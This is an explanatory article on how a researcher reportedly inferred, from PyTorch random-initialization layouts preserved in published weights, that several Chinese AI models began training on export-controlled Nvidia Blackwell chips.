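# How Will DePue identified Nvidia Blackwell chips from the published weights of Chinese AI models

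## What the report found and what you need to know to follow it

On 12 November 2026 Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, reported that six AI models from Chinese companies contain numerical traces of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which require a US government license to export to China. He worked entirely from the models' weights, which the companies themselves had published online. Weights are the numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, that determine how a model turns input into output. His Unemployment Labs report, *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, covers models that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Ant Group have released since April 2026. Earlier models from these companies match Hopper, Nvidia's previous generation of chips.

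Before training begins, software fills a model's weights with random values, and the position of each value depends on how many processors the chip has. Training changes most of these values beyond easy recognition but leaves some almost unchanged, and DePue used those to work out what kind of chip had generated them. He calls the match a fingerprint. Concluding that the same kind of chip also did the training requires a further inference.

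The table gives the eleven models in which he follows the change from one generation to the other.

| Company | Model | Released | Chip group that created the starting values |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Hopper (company disclosed H800) |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | Blackwell, B200 or B300 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | Blackwell, GB200 or GB300 |
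| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2 | July 2025 | Hopper (company disclosed H800) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | Hopper (company disclosed H800) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Blackwell, GB200 or GB300 |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K3.1-Pro | November 2026 | Blackwell, GB200 or GB300 |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M2.7 | April 2026 | Hopper |
| MiniMax | MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | Blackwell, B200 or B300 |
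| Ant Group | Ling-3.0-flash | August 2026 | Hopper |
| Ant Group | Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | Blackwell, GB200 or GB300 |

DeepSeek released its two V4 models in the same month, yet their fingerprints belong to different groups of Blackwell chips, so the company apparently used at least two kinds of Blackwell system. Kimi K3.1-Pro starts from the same random seed as Kimi K3, and DePue suspects that it is K3 with further training. If he is right, the six models come from five sets of starting values. He therefore leaves K3.1-Pro out of his estimates of the size of the training runs.

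Release dates are also only a loose guide to when a company changed chips, because a developer can keep building new products from old weights. Six weeks before K3, for example, Moonshot posted Kimi K2.7-Code, which consists mostly of weights from the Hopper period but has a small part that matches the B200 or B300. A developer that released a model with a Hopper fingerprint in the summer of 2026 may therefore already have had Blackwell chips.

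Not every Chinese developer made the change. The newest models DePue could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper. He found no Nvidia fingerprint in LongCat-2.0, a model from the delivery company Meituan, which says it trained the model entirely on specialized AI chips.

### The author and the publication

DePue left a computer science degree at the University of Michigan, founded startups, and joined OpenAI through its residency program, according to Analytics India Magazine's *Meet the College Dropout Who Helped OpenAI Build Sora*. At OpenAI he worked on defenses against attempts to trick models into ignoring their rules, and later on Sora, the company's video generator. TelecomLive's *OpenAI engineer who worked on Sora AI model is starting a new team* quotes his announcement that he had returned to OpenAI after a long break to start a small team on a "high-risk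 bet" that might lead to superintelligence. By November 2026 he had left again. Antipov (2026), in *Шесть нейросетей выдали тайну, которую их разработчики предпочли не раскрывать*, and PC Format's *DeepSeek i Kimi na układach Blackwell* (2026) both describe him as a former employee.

Unemployment Labs published the report on its own website, with DePue as the only named author. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using ...* (2026) calls the group "an independent research outfit". DePue also announced the work on X and posted a public repository with selected rows of weights and the scripts to check them (Jones, *DeepSeek Blackwell Claim*, 2026). The report covers five models, including the older DeepSeek-V3. OpenAI competes with the four companies he examined, which would be a reason for caution if the evidence were private, but a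 skeptical reader can download the same weights and run the comparison.

### Weights, and what it means to publish them

A language model predicts the next piece of text by turning the text so far into numbers, then multiplying and adding these with its weights, layer after layer. The weights are stored in large rectangular tables. One table has a row for each token, which is a word or fragment of a word in the model's vocabulary. Developers usually reserve a few rows for tokens that never appear in the training text, so training tends to change those rows very little.

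Publishing a model's weights means putting the files that hold these numbers online. Anyone with enough hardware can then run the model, modify it, or study the numbers as DePue did. If a developer keeps the weights private, customers send requests to the model over the internet and see only its answers, so DePue's method can't be used on it.

Developers can publish a model's weights without explaining how they produced them. Hugging Face's *AI hardware choices are highly variable and sparsely disclosed* examined the 4,000 most-downloaded models, as of early May 2026, on the company's platform, which is the main public library of open models. It looked for mentions of training hardware in the models' description pages, code repositories and technical papers. One gap it found is that DeepSeek's description pages and technical reports do not mention Ascend chips from the Chinese manufacturer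 Huawei, although many press reports say DeepSeek trains on them. For models like these, a way to identify the hardware from the weights would supply information the developer left out, at least about the first step of the model's creation.

### Initialization and seeds

Training improves a model by adjusting its weights a little at a time, so each weight needs a starting value. In a step called initialization, software sets the weights to random values before training begins. The values have to differ because if all the weights in a layer started out equal, training would adjust them equally and they would stay equal.

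A computer normally gets random values from a pseudorandom number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but is completely determined by a starting number called the seed. The generator that matters here is part of PyTorch, a widely used software library for building AI models. Owen (2026), in *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means*, identifies it as Philox. With the same seed and settings, Philox produces the same numbers every time, which lets engineers restart an experiment from exactly the same point. It also means that an outsider who finds the right seed can recompute the numbers long after the company generated them.

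The seed alone does not fully determine the result. According to PyTorch's documentation, which Jones cites, identical seeds do not guarantee identical results across software versions, across platforms, or between a computer's central processor and its graphics chip. DePue exploits a difference of this sort between graphics chips. Two chips with the same seed draw on the same supply of random numbers but put them in different places if one has more processors than the other. DePue calls this assignment of numbers to places the layout, and his search has to recover it together with the seed.

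### GPUs, SMs, Hopper and Blackwell

A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is a chip that performs many simple calculations at once. GPUs were first used to draw three-dimensional scenes in video games, according to China Money Network's *China's AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026). They are also very well suited to training AI models, which consists mostly of simple calculations in enormous numbers. Developers connect hundreds or thousands of GPUs for a single large training run.

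An Nvidia GPU contains processing units called streaming multiprocessors, or SMs. Each SM runs many threads in parallel, and each thread does a share of the work. When PyTorch initializes a large enough block of weights, it uses 2,048 threads per SM, so a chip with more SMs splits the block among more threads. Nvidia normally disables some of the SMs on a large chip, partly so that it can sell chips with a few defective ones. The number of active SMs is the same for every chip of a given model but differs between models, so it can be used to identify the model.

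Hopper and Blackwell are successive generations of Nvidia's data center GPUs, introduced in 2022 and 2024. The Hopper chips that matter here are the H100 SXM (the version of the H100 that mounts directly on a server board), the H200, and the H800, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under an earlier round of export rules. All three have 132 active SMs. The Blackwell B200 and B300 have 148. The GB200 and GB300, which combine Blackwell GPUs with an Nvidia-designed CPU, have 152 per GPU.

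A fingerprint reveals only a chip's SM count. That is enough to distinguish Hopper from Blackwell, and a B200 from a GB200, but not chips with the same count. This is why the table lists the Blackwell chips in pairs and includes the H800 only where the developer had named it. Judging by the weights alone, DeepSeek-V3 could equally have started on an H100 SXM or an H200.

### Why the chip generation matters

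Exporting any of the four Blackwell chips in the table to China requires a US license, and DePue notes that there are no reports of one. The US government cites the military uses of AI to justify restricting the most advanced chips, but in 2026 it loosened the rules for the H200, a Hopper chip, in return for a 25% share of sales, according to China Money Network. A Chinese company with a Hopper fingerprint in its model may have bought the chips legally. If the fingerprint is from Blackwell, it is unclear how the company got access to the chips, though it may have rented computers in another country.

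US officials had accused Chinese labs of using Blackwell chips before DePue did. *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (Reuters, 2026) reported a senior official's claim that DeepSeek had trained a model on Blackwell. *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026) reported a similar government claim about Moonshot. Neither claim came with published technical evidence.

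### The method in steps

DePue's procedure goes in this order:

1. Take the published weights of a model and find places that training has probably changed very little, such as the rows for tokens that never occurred in the training text.
2. Choose a candidate seed and a candidate thread count, compute the starting values they would have produced, and compare these with the published weights. Repeat this for other candidates. Across all the models, DePue's search covered roughly 6 trillion combinations.
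3. Keep the combination that fits best, and divide its thread count by 2,048 to get the number of SMs.
4. Test that combination, without adjusting it, on weights that played no part in the search.
5. Where possible, run the initialization on a physical chip of the suspected kind and compare the output with the published weights. DePue did this for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. Check too whether a chip from another manufacturer, AMD, could have left the same pattern.
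6. Apply the method to models whose developers have disclosed their hardware, and see whether it gives the right answer.

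## How the number of processors on a chip decides where each starting value goes

To test a candidate seed and thread count, DePue has to compute the starting values that a GPU would have produced with them. PyTorch's source code is public, so anyone can work out how it generates these values. PyTorch takes random numbers from Philox, converts them to the distribution the developer wants, and divides the work of writing them into the table among the GPU's threads. The number of SMs on the chip affects only how PyTorch divides the work.

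### Philox

Many random number generators compute each number from the previous one. That is awkward on a GPU, where hundreds of thousands of threads need random numbers at once. Philox is a counter-based generator, which computes each number directly from the seed and a position in the sequence. A thread can get the millionth number without computing the 999,999 before it. An outsider can also check a few reserved rows near the end of a table without regenerating all the rows above them.

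Philox keeps the position in a counter of four 32-bit numbers and the seed in a key of two. It scrambles the counter in ten rounds. Each round multiplies two of the four numbers by fixed constants, splits each product into an upper and a lower half, and combines the upper halves bit by bit with the other two numbers and the key. The combined numbers and the lower halves form the counter for the next round, and the key changes by a fixed amount. The counter after the tenth round is the output. Nvidia's *Device API* lists a function that returns four 32-bit numbers from one call to the generator.

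PyTorch gives every thread its own random sequence, called a stream, by putting the thread's number in one half of the counter and its progress through the stream in the other half. So with a given seed, stream 5 holds the same numbers on an H100 as on a B200, but the B200 uses more streams because it has more threads.

Philox is not a secure random number generator. In *Attacks and Remedies for Randomness in AI*, Alich, Eisenbarth and colleagues (2025) found practical attacks on it that take little computation. DePue does not need these attacks because he finds the seed by trying candidates.

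### From raw numbers to a bell curve

Each raw number from Philox is a whole number between 0 and about 4.3 billion, and all of them are equally likely. Developers often want something different for starting weights: many values close to zero and few far from it, in the shape of a bell curve (a normal distribution). PyTorch gets there by first scaling the whole numbers to fractions between 0 and 1. It then applies the Box-Muller transform, which turns two evenly distributed fractions, u0 and u1, into two normally distributed values. Prabhu, Gan and Ghodsi (2026), in *One RNG to Rule Them All*, give the formulas:

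- z0 = √(−2 ln u0) × cos(2π u1)
- z1 = √(−2 ln u0) × sin(2π u1)

This is like choosing a random point on a plane. The fraction u1 sets the point's direction from the center, and u0 sets its distance. The point's two coordinates are the two results. For example, if u0 is 0.5 and u1 is 1/12, the distance is 1.177 and the direction is 30 degrees, so the coordinates are 1.020 and 0.589.

Finally, PyTorch multiplies each value by a standard deviation the developer chose and adds a mean, which is normally zero. Under one common scheme, Kaiming initialization, the standard deviation is √(2/n), where n is the number of inputs to the layer. With 4,096 inputs, it is about 0.022, so the two values in the example become starting weights of 0.0225 and 0.0130.

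On an Nvidia GPU, the sine value comes first in the stream and the cosine value second, and anyone who repeats the calculation must match that order. One call to Philox supplies four raw numbers, which yield two such pairs, or four starting values. If a developer chooses evenly distributed starting weights instead, PyTorch skips Box-Muller, but the rule for where the values go is the same.

### How PyTorch divides a table among threads

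PyTorch treats a newly created table as one long line of values, with each row following the one above it, and numbers the positions from 0. In a table with 4,096 columns, the first value of the second row is at position 4,096. The source code then fills the line as follows:

1. It groups threads into blocks of 256 and calculates how many blocks would give every position a thread of its own.
2. It looks up the chip's number of SMs and the maximum number of threads that each SM can hold. On the data center GPUs in DePue's study the maximum is 2,048, or eight blocks. PyTorch therefore uses at most eight blocks per SM. On an H100 SXM, with 132 SMs, this limit is 1,056 blocks, or 270,336 threads.
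3. Each thread computes four values from its stream. If T is the total number of threads, thread t writes the four values at positions t, t + T, t + 2T and t + 3T.
4. If the table is longer than 4T, each thread computes four more values and carries on from position t + 4T, and so on to the end of the table.

If we call the values in a stream draws and number them from 0, thread t writes draw q at position t + qT. Since t is smaller than T, dividing a position i by T gives q as the whole-number part, written floor(i/T), and t as the remainder, written i mod T. So **position i receives draw floor(i/T) of stream i mod T**.

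An H100 SXM has 270,336 threads. Dividing position 1,000,000 by that number gives 3 with 188,992 left over, so the position receives draw 3 of stream 188,992. On a B200, with 303,104 threads, the same position receives draw 3 of stream 90,688, and on a GB200, with 311,296 threads, it receives draw 3 of stream 66,112. These three draws are unrelated numbers, even though all three chips used the same seed.

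The order in which the threads finish doesn't matter, because each thread writes only to its own positions. The same chip with the same software therefore fills the table identically every time.

Reproducing a real model involves two complications. First, PyTorch splits a table that is too large for 32-bit addressing into pieces, and the rule starts again from 0 in each piece. Second, the order in which the software creates the tables matters, because after filling one table, PyTorch moves the starting point of every stream forward so that the next table gets fresh numbers. For a table of n values, it moves the starting point by 4 × (floor((n − 1)/(4T)) + 1) places. After a table of 100 million values, that is 372 places on an H100 SXM, 332 on a B200 and 324 on a GB200. To compute a later table from the seed, one therefore also needs to know how far the earlier tables have advanced the streams.

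### Why two chips agree only at the start of a table

Suppose two chips have different thread counts, T1 and T2, and start from the same seed and the same point in the streams. Barring coincidence, a position receives the same value on both chips only if it receives the same draw q from the same stream t. That requires t + qT1 = t + qT2, or q(T1 − T2) = 0. Since T1 and T2 differ, q must be 0. The chips therefore agree only on the first min(T1, T2) positions, where both are still using the first draw of each stream.

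Owen retells a small example from DePue's report that illustrates this. It has a line of empty boxes and either 48 or 40 workers, each with a fixed list of numbers. The table shows the rule applied to a few of the boxes, with boxes, workers and draws numbered from 0.

| Box | Filled by 48 workers | Filled by 40 workers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Worker 0, draw 0 | Worker 0, draw 0 |
| 39 | Worker 39, draw 0 | Worker 39, draw 0 |
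| 40 | Worker 40, draw 0 | Worker 0, draw 1 |
| 48 | Worker 0, draw 1 | Worker 8, draw 1 |
| 100 | Worker 4, draw 2 | Worker 20, draw 2 |
| 240 | Worker 0, draw 5 | Worker 0, draw 6 |

The two lines match for the first 40 boxes and never match again. The same worker fills box 240 in both lines, but the smaller team has gone through its lists faster, so its worker is already one number further down the list.

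In DePue's version of the example, 6% of the values end up in the same place. Only 40 boxes can match, so that figure implies a line of roughly 650 boxes, and a longer line would give a lower percentage. When an H100 SXM and a B200 each fill a table of 100 million values, the two tables match in the first 270,336 positions, about 0.27% of the total.

The pattern is especially simple in a table with 4,096 columns. Because 4,096 is twice 2,048, each pass through the streams fills exactly half as many rows as the chip has SMs, which is 66 rows on an H100 SXM, 74 on a B200 and 76 on a GB200. Row 100, counting from 0, holds the second draws of the streams whose first draws filled row 34 on an H100 SXM, row 26 on a B200, or row 24 on a GB200. A single row that training has not changed can therefore be enough to tell the three chips apart, if it is far enough down the table.

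### Checking the rule on real chips

PyTorch users noticed this effect well before DePue used it to identify hardware. In the forum thread *Randn output differs locally vs Google Colab instance with same seed*, a user of the image generator Stable Diffusion found that a laptop with a GeForce GTX 950M no longer produced the same pictures as Google's Colab cloud service. The user traced the problem to PyTorch's random numbers, which matched on the two machines from index 0 to 10,239 but not from 10,240 onward.

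The rule explains this if the GTX 950M has 5 SMs, because it would then have 5 × 2,048 = 10,240 threads. At index 10,240 the laptop has used every thread once, so it returns to stream 0 and takes draw 1, which is 0.2480. The Colab machine has more threads, so it takes draw 0 of stream 10,240, which is −0.1346. K. Frank, who answered the question, got the Colab value on a GeForce GTX 1050 Ti. He noticed that the mismatch began just after 10 × 1,024 values but didn't think that was a good reason for it.

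Nobody in the discussion gives the laptop chip's SM count. The figure of 5 is inferred from the rule, so it can't be used to test the rule. Another discussion, *Why is torch.rand different on different devices for big indices*, provides a better test because the expected thread counts are known. The questioner generated a million evenly distributed values with the same seed on an RTX 3090, an A100 and an H100, and printed the values around two indices. The A100 has 108 SMs according to Nvidia, which at 2,048 threads each gives 221,184 threads. The RTX 3090, a chip for gaming PCs, has 82 SMs that hold only 1,536 threads each, for a total of 125,952.

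| Index | RTX 3090 | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 125,950 | 0.5327 | 0.5327 | 0.5327 |
| 125,951 | 0.4037 | 0.4037 | 0.4037 |
| 125,952 | 0.5954 | 0.4867 | 0.4867 |
| 125,953 | 0.2597 | 0.9688 | 0.9688 |
| 221,182 | 0.6247 | 0.1685 | 0.1685 |
| 221,183 | 0.3700 | 0.8799 | 0.8799 |
| 221,184 | 0.1930 | 0.5954 | 0.7291 |
| 221,185 | 0.9421 | 0.2597 | 0.4280 |

The RTX 3090's values first differ from those of the other two chips at position 125,952, and the A100's first differ from the H100's at 221,184, exactly as the rule predicts. The matching values are even stronger evidence. The pair 0.5954 and 0.2597 appears at 125,952 on the RTX 3090 and at 221,184 on the A100, and under the rule both places should hold draw 1 of streams 0 and 1. The questioner did not specify the version of the H100, but all versions have more than 221,186 threads, so the H100 should still be on draw 0 throughout,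 and it is.

The limit of 2,048 threads per SM applies only to certain chips, and PyTorch looks up the limit for the GPU it is running on. Dividing a thread count by 2,048 gives the right number of SMs for the chips in DePue's study but the wrong number for an RTX 3090.

PyTorch users have received contradictory advice about this. In *Manual Seed Non-deterministic on Different GPUs*, Sam Gross wrote in 2019 that the same seed and software versions should give consistent numbers even on a different physical GPU. A later answer in *Unreproducible pseudorandomness using CPU* calls that comment invalid. The position rule is consistent with both answers. Gross's example generated a single value, which is always draw 0 of stream 0 on any chip. Two GPUs of the same model will also generate the same values for a table of any size.

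PyTorch's current documentation, *Reproducibility* (2026), extends the warning to individual commits, the small changes developers make to the code between releases. So the layout is a by-product of how the code works, and PyTorch's developers are free to change it. If a company used a version with a different rule, DePue would have to reconstruct that version before he could recognize its layouts. Otherwise, he would most likely find no match, rather than a match to the wrong chip.

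### Which chips share a thread count

The table gives the SM and thread counts of the chips that matter here and of some others that Chinese developers might have used. The last column shows how many rows of a 4,096-column weight table each chip fills before it returns to stream 0.

| Chips | Generation | Active SMs | Threads | Rows per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | Hopper | 78 | 159,744 | 39 |
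| A100 | Ampere | 108 | 221,184 | 54 |
| H100 PCIe | Hopper | 114 | 233,472 | 57 |
| H100 SXM, H100 NVL, H200, H800, GH200 | Hopper | 132 | 270,336 | 66 |
| B200, B300 | Blackwell | 148 | 303,104 | 74 |
| GB200, GB300 | Blackwell | 152 | 311,296 | 76 |

The figures for the A100 and for the SXM and PCIe versions of the H100 come from Nvidia. *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* also lists 132 active SMs for the H100 NVL and the GH200. Despite its name, the GH200 contains a Hopper GPU, so it belongs with the H100 SXM, not the GB200. The H800 and Blackwell counts come from the Unemployment Labs report.

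The H20, which Nvidia designed to comply with US export rules for China, is the least certain entry. Nvidia never disclosed its core count, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance*. The figure of 78 SMs comes from a Geekbench 6 benchmark result. If that figure is right, a model that started on H20s would be easy to distinguish from one that started on H800s.

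The layout cannot distinguish between chips in the same row of the table. This matters for Hopper because the 132-SM group includes chips that came under different export rules. It matters less for Blackwell because all four chips require a license.

A Hopper chip can't be mistaken for a Blackwell chip by its SM count. According to Nvidia, the full Hopper chip has 144 SMs before any are disabled, which is still fewer than 148. Chips that hold 1,536 threads per SM, like the RTX 3090, can't produce either Blackwell layout, because neither 303,104 nor 311,296 is a multiple of 1,536. An AMD chip can produce them if someone configures it to use 148 or 152 of its processing units, so DePue has to rule that out from small differences in arithmetic.

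### When no fingerprint arises

A table can't distinguish two chips if it has no more positions than either has threads. Every position then receives draw 0 of its own stream, so the number of SMs has no effect. A table needs more than 270,336 values to distinguish an H100 SXM from a B200, and more than 303,104 to distinguish a B200 from a GB200. The thread *Reproducibility Issue of torch.tensor.exponential_()* reports a similar effect of size on an RTX 3090 and an A5000. The two GPUs produced the same values for a table of 97,000. For a table of 126,100, most values matched but the last few rows differed.

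Most tables in a large language model are well above these limits. A table with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 16.8 million values, enough for an H100 SXM to go through its streams 62 times. But even in a table this size, the opening rows look the same on every chip in the comparison. If only rows among the first 66 survived training, they could confirm a seed but could not distinguish Hopper from Blackwell by their positions alone.

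A small table can contain indirect evidence of the chip if PyTorch filled it after a large one. Filling the large table moves the streams forward by a different number of places on different chips, as in the example of 372, 332 and 324, so the small table begins at a different point in the streams even though its own layout is the same on all of them. To use this evidence, an investigator would have to know which tables the software created earlier, their sizes, and the order in which it created them.

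The starting values carry no trace of the GPU if the developer generated them on a central processor (CPU) and then copied them to the GPU. PyTorch uses a different generator on the CPU. In *Even with the same seed, different random numbers are generated*, a user set the seed to 10 on both devices and got −0.6014, −1.0122 and −0.3023 from the CPU but −0.1029, 1.6810 and −0.2708 from the GPU. Some programmers prefer the CPU because the GPU's output varies. A 2022 discussion about an image-generation library, reproduced in Lightrun's *Use consistent random number generation across hardware*, included a proposal to generate all random values on the CPU, where they seemed to be consistent on any hardware. A company might do the same with its starting weights, for convenience or to hide its hardware.

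Other software can have the same effect. A program that numbered its streams by position in the table instead of by thread would produce the same starting values on a chip with 10 SMs as on a chip with 152. A developer could also write its own initialization code that divides the work differently. The weights might then still depend on the chip, but they would follow a rule that nobody outside the company knows.

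If a developer spreads a model over several GPUs and each GPU creates part of a table, the position rule applies to each part separately, counting from 0 at the start of that part. An investigator who counted positions across the whole table would look for the values in the wrong places and could miss a fingerprint.

The absence of a fingerprint is therefore weak evidence about hardware. DePue found none in Meituan's LongCat-2.0, as one would expect if Meituan used the specialized AI chips it describes, but CPU initialization or unfamiliar software on Nvidia GPUs could give the same result.

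## Recover the seed and the processor count from trained weights

The position rule gives the starting values for any seed and thread count, but a developer publishes the weights only after training. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was trained on 32 trillion tokens of text, according to *DeepSeek V4*, a third-party summary of the company's models. DePue therefore has to find places where the finished weights still resemble the starting ones. The resemblance is almost perfect in a few rows of one table, but so faint in the other weights that he can detect it only by combining a great many of them.

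### Why some rows keep their starting values

The best-preserved values are in the embedding table, which has a row of numbers for each token. When the model reads a token, it looks up that row and uses the numbers to represent the token in all later calculations.

After each batch of text, the training software computes a gradient for every weight, which measures how a small change in that weight would have affected the model's prediction errors. It then adjusts the weights slightly to reduce those errors. If a token didn't occur in the batch, the model didn't look up its row, so changing the row would have made no difference and the gradient is exactly zero. If a token never occurs in the training text, the gradient for its row is zero at every step.

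Some tokens in a vocabulary never or rarely occur in the training text. Developers fix the size of the table before training and leave spare rows so that they can later add tokens with special functions, such as marking the start of a search request. They may also add rows so that the total divides evenly among the GPUs. Other tokens go unused by accident, because a developer normally builds the vocabulary from a sample of text and then trains the model on a different collection. If a string is common in the sample but rare in the collection, it gets a row that is rarely used in training. The best-known example is SolidGoldMagikarp, a Reddit username that has its own token in the vocabulary of OpenAI's GPT-2.

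The model has a second table with a row for each token, the prediction head, which it uses to score every token as a possible next one. Training lowers the score of every token that did not come next, so an unused token's row in this table changes slightly at every step. Some developers use one table as both the embedding and the prediction head, mostly in small models, and then the embedding rows of unused tokens change too. DePue's best evidence therefore depends on whether the developer kept the two tables separate.

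How far a push moves a row depends on the optimizer, the algorithm that turns gradients into changes in the weights. AMD's guide to training V4-Flash on its GPUs lists AdamW as the optimizer for the embedding table and the prediction head, and Muon, a newer optimizer, for most other weights. AdamW keeps two running averages for each weight, one of the gradient and one of its square. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, multiplies the result by a small number called the learning rate, and moves the weight by that amount. If the gradient has always been zero, the weight doesn't move. But because of the division, a weight with tiny gradients moves about as fast as one with large gradients.

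A single appearance of a token can therefore visibly change its row. With commonly used settings (0.9 and 0.95 for the two averages), one appearance late in training moves each number in the row by a total of about six times the learning rate over the next few dozen steps. If the learning rate is 0.0002, each number moves by about 0.0012, which is 6% of a starting standard deviation of 0.02. The row would still have a correlation of 0.998 with its starting values, but few of its numbers would be exactly the same. A hundred widely spaced appearances would lower the correlation to about 0.86 if they moved the row in random directions, or 0.17 if they all moved it in the same direction.

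Antipov reports that DePue selected 469 rows of V4-Flash and that most of them exactly match the output of a physical chip. A few appearances of their tokens in the training data would explain why the others only nearly match. Kimi K3 has only 13 preserved rows, but that is more than enough because each row contains thousands of numbers.

These counts may not be a good guide to later models. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the paper on V4-Flash's successor, describes a different way of updating the embedding table and prediction head, called Sinkhorn-balanced updates. A developer can also start using spare tokens after the main training run, for example to mark turns in a conversation, and training on them will change their rows.

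### Weight decay, rounding and compression

A row that receives no gradients can still change through weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step to keep weights from growing too large. In AdamW, weight decay multiplies each weight by 1 − ηλ at every step, where η is the learning rate and λ is the strength of the decay. Over many steps, this multiplies the weight by about exp(−λ × the sum of the learning rates). With λ = 0.1 and an average learning rate of 0.0002, 100,000 steps multiply it by about e^−2, or 0.135.

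Weight decay shrinks all the numbers in an unused row by the same factor, so it doesn't affect their correlation with the starting values. But the numbers won't match the starting values exactly unless the investigator works out the factor and corrects for it. The exact matches in V4-Flash suggest that DeepSeek applied no decay to those rows, or that rounding removed its effect.

Decay can disappear in rounding because developers often store weights in BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Neighboring BF16 numbers are at least 0.39% apart. The decay in the example shrinks a weight by only 0.002% per step, so if the software rounds to BF16 after each step, it gets the old value back every time. Many developers avoid this by keeping a more precise copy of the weights during training, so the decay accumulates and only the published version is in BF16.

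Rounding alone barely changes a preserved row. The starting weight of 0.0225 in the Box-Muller example, or 0.02253 to one more digit, becomes 0.02258 in BF16. The correlation across a whole row stays above 0.9999. To look for exact matches, an investigator only has to round the candidate values the same way before comparing them.

Storing weights in fewer bits discards more information. According to *DeepSeek V4*, the V4 models use 8-bit numbers for their basic weights and 4-bit numbers for their routed experts, which are specialized subnetworks. The model uses only a few experts for each token, but together they contain most of its weights. Rounding a weight to a typical 8-bit format can change it by up to about 6%. A typical 4-bit format has only 15 distinct values, which are multiplied by a scale factor shared across a small block of weights.

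This compression would make many different starting values in a preserved row indistinguishable. The row has thousands of numbers, so it could still reveal the seed and the layout, but it would no longer show the tiny arithmetic differences that DePue uses to distinguish Nvidia's chips from AMD's. Developers usually leave the embedding table uncompressed, as DeepSeek did with V3.

The faint traces elsewhere survive compression well. The changes from training are already much larger than the traces, and rounding errors add only a little more noise. If the weights roughly follow a bell curve, a 4-bit format with suitable scale factors lowers the correlation by one or two percent of its value. Even if a developer kept only the sign of each weight, the correlation would still be √(2/π), or about 80%, of its value before compression.

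### Faint traces in the other weights

Consider a weight that training has changed a great deal. Its final value is the starting value, shrunk by weight decay, plus the sum of all the changes that training made. Let a be the fraction of the starting value that remains after decay. If the changes are unrelated to the starting values, the correlation between start and finish across a large table is

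r = a × (standard deviation of the starting values) / (standard deviation of the final values).

Suppose the standard deviation is 0.02 for the starting values and 0.03 for the final ones, and decay has removed 99.25% of each starting value, so that a = 0.0075. The correlation is then 0.005. This is too small to see by looking at individual weights, because a weight that started out positive is only very slightly more likely to end up above average than below it.

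Decay damages the trace much more here than in the preserved rows, because training keeps adding new changes while the original value fades. The original value also fades exponentially, so training twice as long at the same average learning rate squares the surviving fraction, turning 0.0075 into 0.000056. A long training run with strong decay could make the trace too weak to use in practice.

Other researchers have found that a model's random starting weights have lasting effects, though they measured something different. *SeedPrints* found that untrained models favor some tokens over others in their predictions, in a pattern that depends on the seed. The pattern was weak but remained detectable throughout training in models built like LLaMA and Qwen. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) attributes the pattern to parts of an untrained model's architecture that push its internal representations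 of different texts toward a single direction, which the seed determines.

Both papers propose using these biases to tell whether one model descends from another. Their results make it less surprising that a trace of the seed could last through trillions of tokens of training. But neither paper shows that individual weights stay correlated with their starting values, so neither tests DePue's measurements.

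### The search

DePue compared thousands of values, from both preserved rows and trained weights, according to Emergent's *Six Chinese AI Models Show Blackwell GPU Fingerprints*. Someone repeating the work could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a table and find its preserved rows. The vocabulary file that comes with a model often labels its spare tokens. The length of a row, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared values, provides a check. If 4,096 starting values have a standard deviation of s, the length is close to 64s, and it varies by only about 1% from row to row. Unused rows therefore form a tight cluster.
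2. Set some of the weights aside for a later test.
3. Pick a candidate seed and thread count. Use the position rule to find which draw of which stream belongs at each chosen position, and compute those values with Philox and Box-Muller.
4. Calculate the correlation between the computed values x and the published weights y. Since both have a mean close to zero, this is r = Σxy / √(Σx² × Σy²).
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for the other candidates and keep the one with the highest correlation.
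6. Calculate its correlation on the weights from step 2, without changing anything.

The correlation doesn't depend on the scale of either set of numbers, so the investigator doesn't have to guess what standard deviation the developer chose.

The preserved rows make a search of this size practical. A hundred numbers from one row are enough to reject a wrong candidate, so testing 6 trillion candidates requires computing 600 trillion values. A GPU that computes 100 billion values per second would take less than two hours. If an investigator had to compare 100 million faintly correlated weights for every candidate, the same GPU would take about 190 years. The faint traces are therefore better suited to confirming a result from the preserved rows or testing a short list of likely seeds. If a model has no preserved rows, only the short list is practical to test.

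PyTorch accepts seeds of up to 64 bits, which allows about 18 billion billion possibilities, far too many to try, but people tend to choose simple seeds such as 42 or 1234. A search of 6 trillion candidates could cover all 4.3 billion 32-bit seeds in about 1,400 different arrangements each, though DePue may have divided the search differently. A developer who picked a random 64-bit seed and kept it secret would almost certainly defeat a search like this.

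### What else the investigator has to guess

A seed and a thread count are enough if one GPU created the whole table before creating anything else. Both assumptions are usually wrong for a large model.

When several GPUs each create part of a table, the position rule restarts at the beginning of each part. Suppose eight B200s each create 16,000 rows of a table with 128,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Row 100,000, counting from 0, is row 4,000 of the seventh part, so it begins with draw 54 of stream 16,384. An investigator who assumed that one B200 had created the whole table would look for draw 1,351 of stream 106,496 and find no match, even with the right seed.

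The GPUs may also use different seeds. If all eight used the same one, the eight parts of the table would start out identical, which developers want to avoid. Megatron-LM, Nvidia's library for training large models, adds 2,718 to the developer's seed and then adds the GPU's number within its group. Someone who knows this can calculate the other seeds from the seed of one part. A company's private software might set the seeds by any rule.

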